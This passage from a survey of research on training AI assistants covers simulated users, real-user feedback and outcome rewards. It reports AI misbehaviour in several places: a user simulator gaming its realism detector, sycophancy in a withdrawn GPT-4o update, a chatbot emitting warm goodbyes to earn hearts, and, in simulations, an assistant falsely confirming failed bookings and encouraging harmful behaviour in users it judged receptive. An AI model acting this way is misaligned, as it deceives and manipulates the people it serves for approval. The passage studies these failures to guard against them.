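If the simulator were rewarded only for coverage, it could earn full marks by putting the whole task in its first message, and an assistant that practised with it would never need to ask anything. The naturalness reward discourages this, because real users seldom write that way. Gul and colleagues also gave the simulator a vaguer description of the goal than the judge had, so it couldn't score well just by rewording its instructions.

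The cheating the researchers observed exploited the detector. When they trained the detector only once, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer, longer messages. They then retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

In the comparison of simulators, a conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, passed the quality check and fooled at least one of three detectors.

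| Simulated user | Task conveyed (%) | Fooled a detector (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Suh and colleagues' imitation model | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0, imitation only | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0, no naturalness reward | 90.4 | 42.0 | 20.7 |
| UserLM-2.0, unchanging detector | 88.7 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
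| Real conversations | 96.0 | 100 | 80.2 |

Training against an unchanging detector made the simulator less convincing than training with no naturalness reward. UserLM-2.0 did much better, but fooling one detector in three is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically on its conversations gave them an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 25.3% for the imitation-only version. So reinforcement learning made the simulator much better at conveying a task, but also easier for a detector trained on its conversations to recognise. Long tasks also remain difficult. When a goal had seven parts, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones.

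### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. They recruited 451 online workers in the United States, in three groups that each covered all 165 tasks. Each worker read the instructions written for the simulated customer, played that role with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. They also ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

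They compared behaviour along four dimensions, mostly by counting words and patterns in the customers' messages.

| Dimension | Example of a measure | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer (%) | 29.0 | 1.0 (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Names, codes and numbers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty (%) | 7.3 | 14.6 (GPT-4o) |
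| Reaction to errors | Messages that change the plan (%) | 8.4 | 19.1 (GPT-4o) |

For a measure with the value M for the simulator and H for people, the similarity is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, against 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. An overall index averages the scores on the four dimensions with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match those with people, and how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

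The fourth dimension is the least reliable because its counts include every message, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent. The examples are clearer. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong trip.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did, but specialised simulators such as UserLM-8B made them harder, probably because they were bad at following the role. *MIMESIS* reports a wider gap, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the user. However, it gives 63.6% as the success rate with people for an agent based on GPT-5.5, the same figure Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If the number comes from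 their study, part of the wider gap is due to using a stronger agent with the simulators.

A simulator can also get the success rate roughly right while behaving quite unlike a person. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates within each level. When GPT-4o played the user, the rates differed from those with human users by 9.6 percentage points on average, compared with a difference of 8.1 points between groups of people.

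The survey also casts some doubt on τ-bench's scoring. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Customers can't see the database and may not notice that the agent booked the wrong fare. But the program also rejects sensible but unanticipated solutions, and some of its answer keys were wrong. A real customer who thinks the agent has failed will probably call again, whatever the database contains.

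*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes from tests on τ-bench that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons. They suggest then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Why a better prompt isn't enough

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator behave more like people by instructing GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt on 50 tasks, so a different prompt might work better.

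*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested ways to make simulated users write more like real people searching for information through conversation. By default, the simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real ones wrote 12.8. The paper tried an instruction to be brief, a program that repeatedly revised the prompt, and examples of real messages, but a classifier could still tell real messages from simulated ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Fine-tuning a small model on real messages, and then on those of its own messages that looked most human, lowered the AUC to 0.45. That test used only 82 turns from real conversations, so it might not detect small differences.

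The verbose simulator also made search systems look better than they were, since a long, complete request is easier to answer. On questions where real users' wording found little, it overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. The instruction to be brief cut the error to 0.087, and fine-tuning cut it to 0.014, a remaining error that could be due to chance. But realistic messages mattered less for ranking systems against each other. The ranking depended on a language model's judgments of the search results, and it agreed fairly well with human assessors whether or not the simulated user had a personality.

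### Missing the range of real users

A simulator might write convincing messages and still represent only one kind of person. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared whole populations of real and simulated users. They had 24 simulators pursue the same goals as the users in 5,000 real conversations about programming and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, responded to answers and so on, leaving out the topic. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

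If P and Q are the shares of real and simulated users in the clusters, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The divergence is 0 if real and simulated users have identical shares in every cluster. It grows both when a simulator leaves out common behaviour and when it produces too much behaviour that is rare among people. For example, if there were only two clusters, and half of real users but only a tenth of simulated users left out important details at first, the divergence would be about 0.10 (using natural logarithms).

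For programming, the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246 from real users, compared with 0.028 between two sets of real users with similar goals. The gap was larger for writing, where UserLM-8B had the lowest divergence, 0.411, compared with 0.020 between real users, even though it was trained on the collection the test conversations came from. Larger models weren't consistently better. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama came closer to real users than a 70-billion-parameter version. Combining simulators with different habits gave a closer match than using either alone, which suggests that developers could train an assistant with several simulators instead of looking for a perfect one.

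Simulators that score well on one measure of realism can score poorly on another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people's opinions, almost tied for first place on programming, with a divergence of 0.247. But it scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index, and just 0.2% of its conversations were valid in Gul and colleagues' test. A simulator can behave like a typical user in general and still fail to state a particular request. If the simulator is meant for training an assistant, it is more useful to test whether the assistant improves.

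### Do better simulators make better assistants?

Suh and colleagues trained the same assistant with each of their simulators. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on tasks from real users, and its scores out of 100 in simulated conversations.

| Practice partner | Wins on real users' tasks (%) | Score with its own partner | Score with the imitation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
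| Instruction only | 55.4 | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Real opening message | 59.9 | 86.8 | 78.2 |
| Real opening message and a personality | 61.3 | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| Imitation of real users | 68.4 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The assistant with the highest practice score did worst on real users' tasks. Practice scores differ partly because some simulated partners are easier to satisfy, so a high score with a cooperative partner is weak evidence of the assistant's ability. Most of the improvement among the prompted simulators came from using the real opening message, and adding a personality made no significant difference in a direct comparison.

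A larger simulator helped only when it was trained to imitate people. Increasing the imitation simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. A similar increase for a prompted simulator raised the win rate from 60.0% to 63.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

In Suh and colleagues' writing study, people also preferred the assistant that had practised with the imitation simulator, choosing it in 57.3% of direct comparisons with the one that had practised with the simplest prompted simulator. On the tasks from real users, practice with the imitation simulator improved clarity and detail but didn't significantly change the accuracy of numbers or the correctness of code. The evidence that people prefer the resulting assistant is fairly good, but it doesn't show that they would complete more tasks with it.

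*MIMESIS* measured task success. Its simulator first learned to predict real users' messages, then trained on conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Reinforcement learning then taught it 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as changing requirements partway through or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

The researchers trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, then tested both with nine other simulated users in eight settings. The first agent averaged 29.5 and the second 26.1, and the first did better with all nine. It led by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6 as the user, even though GPT-5.6 is presumably more like GPT-5.5 than like *MIMESIS*. This makes it less likely that the first agent did better simply because its training simulator resembled the test users. Adding the coaching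 notes raised the first agent's average to 31.1.

All nine test users were language models, though, and their behaviour may be a poor guide to how patient a customer would be with an agent. Zhou and colleagues' study offers a way to check, since people could play the customer for both agents on a few dozen tasks. Until someone does this, the claim that an agent helps real users get more done after practising with a more realistic simulator rests on results from simulated users.

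## Learning from what real users say and do

Once a company releases an assistant, real people react to it constantly. Their reactions cost less than paid annotation, and training on them avoids the mistakes of simulated users. Developers can use the ratings people give by pressing a button, the messages they write next, and records of how the task turned out.

### What each signal measures and misses

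Suppose an assistant sends a customer a printer driver, and before installing it she presses thumbs up because the answer was quick and friendly. Her rating measures how she felt when she read the reply, so it can't show whether the driver works. Most people never rate anything, and even a thumbs down doesn't show what was wrong.

If a customer replies to a system's answer with "that's for the old model", her message identifies the mistake. But some follow-ups add a wish she hadn't mentioned before, and a customer who sends no follow-up may be satisfied or may have given up and phoned a shop.

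A record that the printer has produced a test page doesn't depend on the user's mood or on whether she writes back. But the company needs access to that record, and the record doesn't show whether this was the printer she wanted to set up.

### Learning from a teacher's words

Early experiments tested whether a model could learn from comments alone. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) used very short stories, such as one in which Mary goes to the kitchen. The learner answers a question about where Mary is, and a scripted teacher replies "Yes, that's right!" or "No, the answer is kitchen."

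Weston's method, forward prediction, trains the model to predict the teacher's reply. The model first gives each possible answer a probability p(a). It then combines these probabilities with the learner's actual answer g:

o = Σₐ p(a) yₐ + p(g) β.

Here yₐ is a list of numbers that represents answer a, and β is another list that marks the answer the learner gave. If the model assigns that answer a high probability p(a), β has a large effect on o, which the model uses to predict the teacher's reply. Predicting whether the teacher will approve requires identifying the right answer, so learning to predict the reply also improves p(a). After training, the developer removes the prediction step and uses p(a) to answer questions.

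With no numerical rewards, this method answered 98% to 100% of the story questions correctly when the teacher's replies included the correct answer after every mistake. Copying only rewarded answers got 20% to 29%, since that approach had no rewards to learn from. In another test, where the teacher said only whether an answer was right, this method's accuracy was 93% if half the recorded answers were correct and 30% if only 1% were.

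In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) replaced the script with paid online workers. They trained a model on 1,000 questions about films, had it answer 10,000 more, and asked the workers to comment on its answers. The table shows accuracy on new questions, with and without an extra reward for every correct answer.

| Method | Without rewards (%) | With rewards (%) |
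|---|---|---|
| Copying correct answers | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Predicting comments | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Both | 43.1 | 44.1 |

Once the model learned from the comments as well as the original 1,000 answers, the rewards added only one point. However, the workers could see the correct answers, which real users often don't know.

Learning after deployment can also become unstable, because the feedback depends on the model that collects it. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, a model trained with forward prediction reached 100% accuracy in the third round. It made so few mistakes that it received almost no negative comments, so it learned to predict the same comment every time, and its accuracy fell to 30%. Giving each kind of comment equal weight in training kept accuracy at about 97%.

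### Asking for feedback and reading moods

Ordinary users don't comment on every answer, so Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a chatbot that asked for feedback when a user seemed dissatisfied (*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, 2019). A separate classifier estimated satisfaction from the conversation, including remarks such as "What are you talking about?" If the estimate was low, the chatbot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the user's answer. If the estimate was high, the chatbot learned to imitate the user's message.

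The classifier needed only 1,000 rated examples to catch 84% of the chatbot's mistakes, and 84% of its warnings were correct. The researchers also tried treating the chatbot's uncertainty about what to say as a warning. This caught nearly every mistake, but only 39% of the warnings were correct, partly because a chatbot can be unsure which of several good replies to choose.

Hancock and colleagues tested the chatbot on picking a person's actual reply out of 20 candidates. Learning from users raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when it started with 20,000 human examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with 131,000. About 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped as much as 60,000 ordinary user messages, but training the chatbot on its own apparently successful replies lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%.

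Imitating satisfied users makes sense in casual chat, where both partners play the same role. A help desk system has a different role from its customers, so imitating them would teach it to report problems instead of solving them. The test also measured how closely the system's replies resembled human ones, and didn't check whether users got what they wanted.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for signs of satisfaction that didn't require asking users. They calculated rewards from recorded chats, then used them in offline reinforcement learning. In a fuller study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected about 46,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. They calculated 30 possible rewards, including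 laughter, the user's sentiment and the length of the conversation, and compared them with users' votes on individual replies. Conversations in which users voted for a reply weren't longer than others, so the researchers didn't train on length. Votes were too rare to provide a good training signal.

The best-rated chatbot trained on a combination of these signs drew more positive sentiment and laughter than the untrained one, but its average ratings for five qualities totaled 12.2, compared with 16.0 for the untrained chatbot. It also repeated itself more, and Jaques and colleagues suspect that it had settled on a narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards. In one example, a trained chatbot told a user "i hope you have a great day", and the user called this very sweet, but a remark like this can get a pleasant reply even when the conversation isn't good.

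### Training language models on follow-up messages

Newer language models can interpret a complaint and rewrite the reply that caused it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% expressed praise, while 26.5% repeated or refined a request with some feedback. For each message with feedback, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the reply that had prompted it. The researchers dropped any rewrite that scored below the original on a reward model that took the user's past preferences into account. Preference tuning then made the remaining rewrites more likely than the originals.

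This training improved personalisation and instruction following in tests based on WildChat users, and a study with human judges supported the result. Two of the paper's other prominent results are weaker evidence for learning from real complaints. The version that achieved a 77.9% win rate on a standard benchmark used the reward model's scores and no complaints. Reasoning accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8% with simulated users, who pointed out errors that human annotators had already found. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's, so the original users had complained about different text.

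Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results from using users' criticism to improve replies. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies in two ways, one using the criticism and the other using only the original request. A reward model scored the version based on the criticism higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the criticism. Training on the content of the criticism helped with short questions written for a benchmark, but not with longer, more complex requests from users.

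One reason may be that a follow-up often contains information that the first request didn't. Suppose a user asks for a program, gets one in Python and then says they wanted JavaScript. Training the model on the first reply rewritten in JavaScript teaches it to guess JavaScript next time. It would be better for the model to learn to ask which language the user wants, or to infer it from their other files, but a rewritten answer doesn't teach either.

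Even finding the criticism is difficult. Liu and colleagues labelled every message in 109 conversations by hand, and GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the messages they had marked as containing feedback. Some users also praised a model for complying with harmful requests, so training it to repeat praised replies could weaken its safeguards.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both sorting the messages and writing new replies. If x is the conversation so far, y the assistant's reply and o the user's next message, each token of the reply receives an advantage:

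Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

The model calculates the probability of its old reply twice, once without the user's next message and once as if it had known that message in advance. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma from 0.5 to 0.05, the comma gets an advantage of log(0.05/0.5) = −2.30. Training then makes the comma less likely but barely changes the probability of "YES". An unrelated follow-up, such as a multiplication question, hardly changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

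They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations, first from a collection selected for containing feedback and then from a random sample.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and programming | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

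The gains are modest, and most shrink or disappear with random conversations. Results for the smaller Qwen3-4B show more clearly that the follow-ups matter. Its score on general requests rose from 37.9 to 46.1 with this method but fell to 18.9 when the researchers trained it to imitate the assistants in the logs. Those assistants were older models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

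The method also adapts quickly to individuals. With simulated users who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. But a user could train it to behave badly just as quickly, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to write replies that fit a given comment, then has it write replies that fit positive comments. This approach could carry a similar risk if users praise replies for the wrong reasons.

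### Ratings in deployed products

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot on heart reactions. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, often when ending a conversation on a warm note. Hearts were most common in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the chatbot. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return, but users can enjoy returning without getting better help.

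They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving hearts a small weight raised their rate by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. If the rate began at the usual 0.1%, the larger gain means only about three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

The abstract emphasises the 28% rise, but the paper's scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The introduction nevertheless says that the model maintained both. The chatbot's tone also became more bubbly. When the researchers optimised too strongly for the heart reward, the chatbot began ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had learned that hearts often follow a warm goodbye, so training produced the goodbye whether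 or not the chatbot had helped.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. User memory may also have contributed. The ratings were probably one cause among several, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of each change separately.

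OpenAI's pre-release checks failed for much the same reason. In a small live test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers and had no specific test for flattery. It completed the release on April 25 and began restoring the old version on April 28. It then promised to test for flattery before each release and to block launches over behavioural problems even when user ratings look good. In an earlier statement, quoted in the OpenAI forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

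### Learning whom to manipulate

A few months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had shown in simulations how much worse this could get. Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

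In another setting, the assistant acted as a therapist. Most simulated users gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a few gave them when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. Treating the two groups differently earned the highest reward, because encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone would have lost good ratings from the other 98%.

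The researchers tried two main remedies:

- They mixed in ordinary safety training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It did improve scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which could give developers false confidence.
- They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

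Language models played all the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The study therefore shows that training can find and exploit such users, but not how many exist. In the booking task, though, the assistant could mislead users who weren't unusually gullible. Anyone who can't see that a booking failed might rate a false confirmation highly and discover the problem only at the airport. Looking one or two messages ahead during training wouldn't reveal the failure either.

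Later evidence from real users also shows that approval can diverge from people's interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower users, in ways they might regret, received thumbs up more often than average. These were a small minority of conversations, and the study suggests that some people may genuinely want to defer to an assistant. It doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, but it suggests that such training could reinforce it.

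### Rewarding outcomes that a program can check

Rewards based on checkable outcomes, such as whether a database contains the right booking or a program passes its tests, are much harder to earn by pleasing the user. They don't automatically make an assistant honest, however.

Suppose a booking tool fails permanently, and 20% of users give the assistant a thumbs up if it admits the failure, while 90% do if it claims the booking succeeded. The table shows the assistant's average reward when a thumbs up and a completed booking are each worth 1.

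| Assistant's message | Rating only | Booking only | Rating plus booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Claims success | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

A reward for bookings alone removes the incentive to lie but doesn't favor honesty, because neither a false message nor an honest one produces a booking. Adding ratings brings back the incentive to lie, since they are then the only part of the reward that differs between the two messages. The developer could remove this incentive by checking the assistant's claim against the tool's log and subtracting at least 0.7 for a false confirmation. The booking reward does encourage the assistant to try again if another attempt might work.

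Checkable outcomes also cover only some of what people want. No database records whether a letter of condolence had the right tone or whether someone made a wise decision about a job. Many of Meta's heart reactions came from conversations like these. Ratings and follow-ups may be the only evidence available for such conversations, so developers need other safeguards against flattery.

Even where a program can check the result, it may check the wrong thing. If a user asks for a table "next Friday" and the assistant chooses the wrong Friday, the restaurant will still confirm the booking. A program that removes duplicates from a list can pass a test for duplicates even if it scrambles an order the user wanted to keep. In both cases, the assistant gets the full reward despite misreading the request, and learns that it didn't need to ask. People who played customers in Zhou and colleagues' study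 also disagreed with some of τ-bench's passes.

Follow-up messages can reveal some of these errors. If an hour later the user moves the restaurant booking to another Friday, the developer could withdraw the reward for the original booking. But the user's plans might have changed, so the developer would need to read the user's message or ask a short question to find out.
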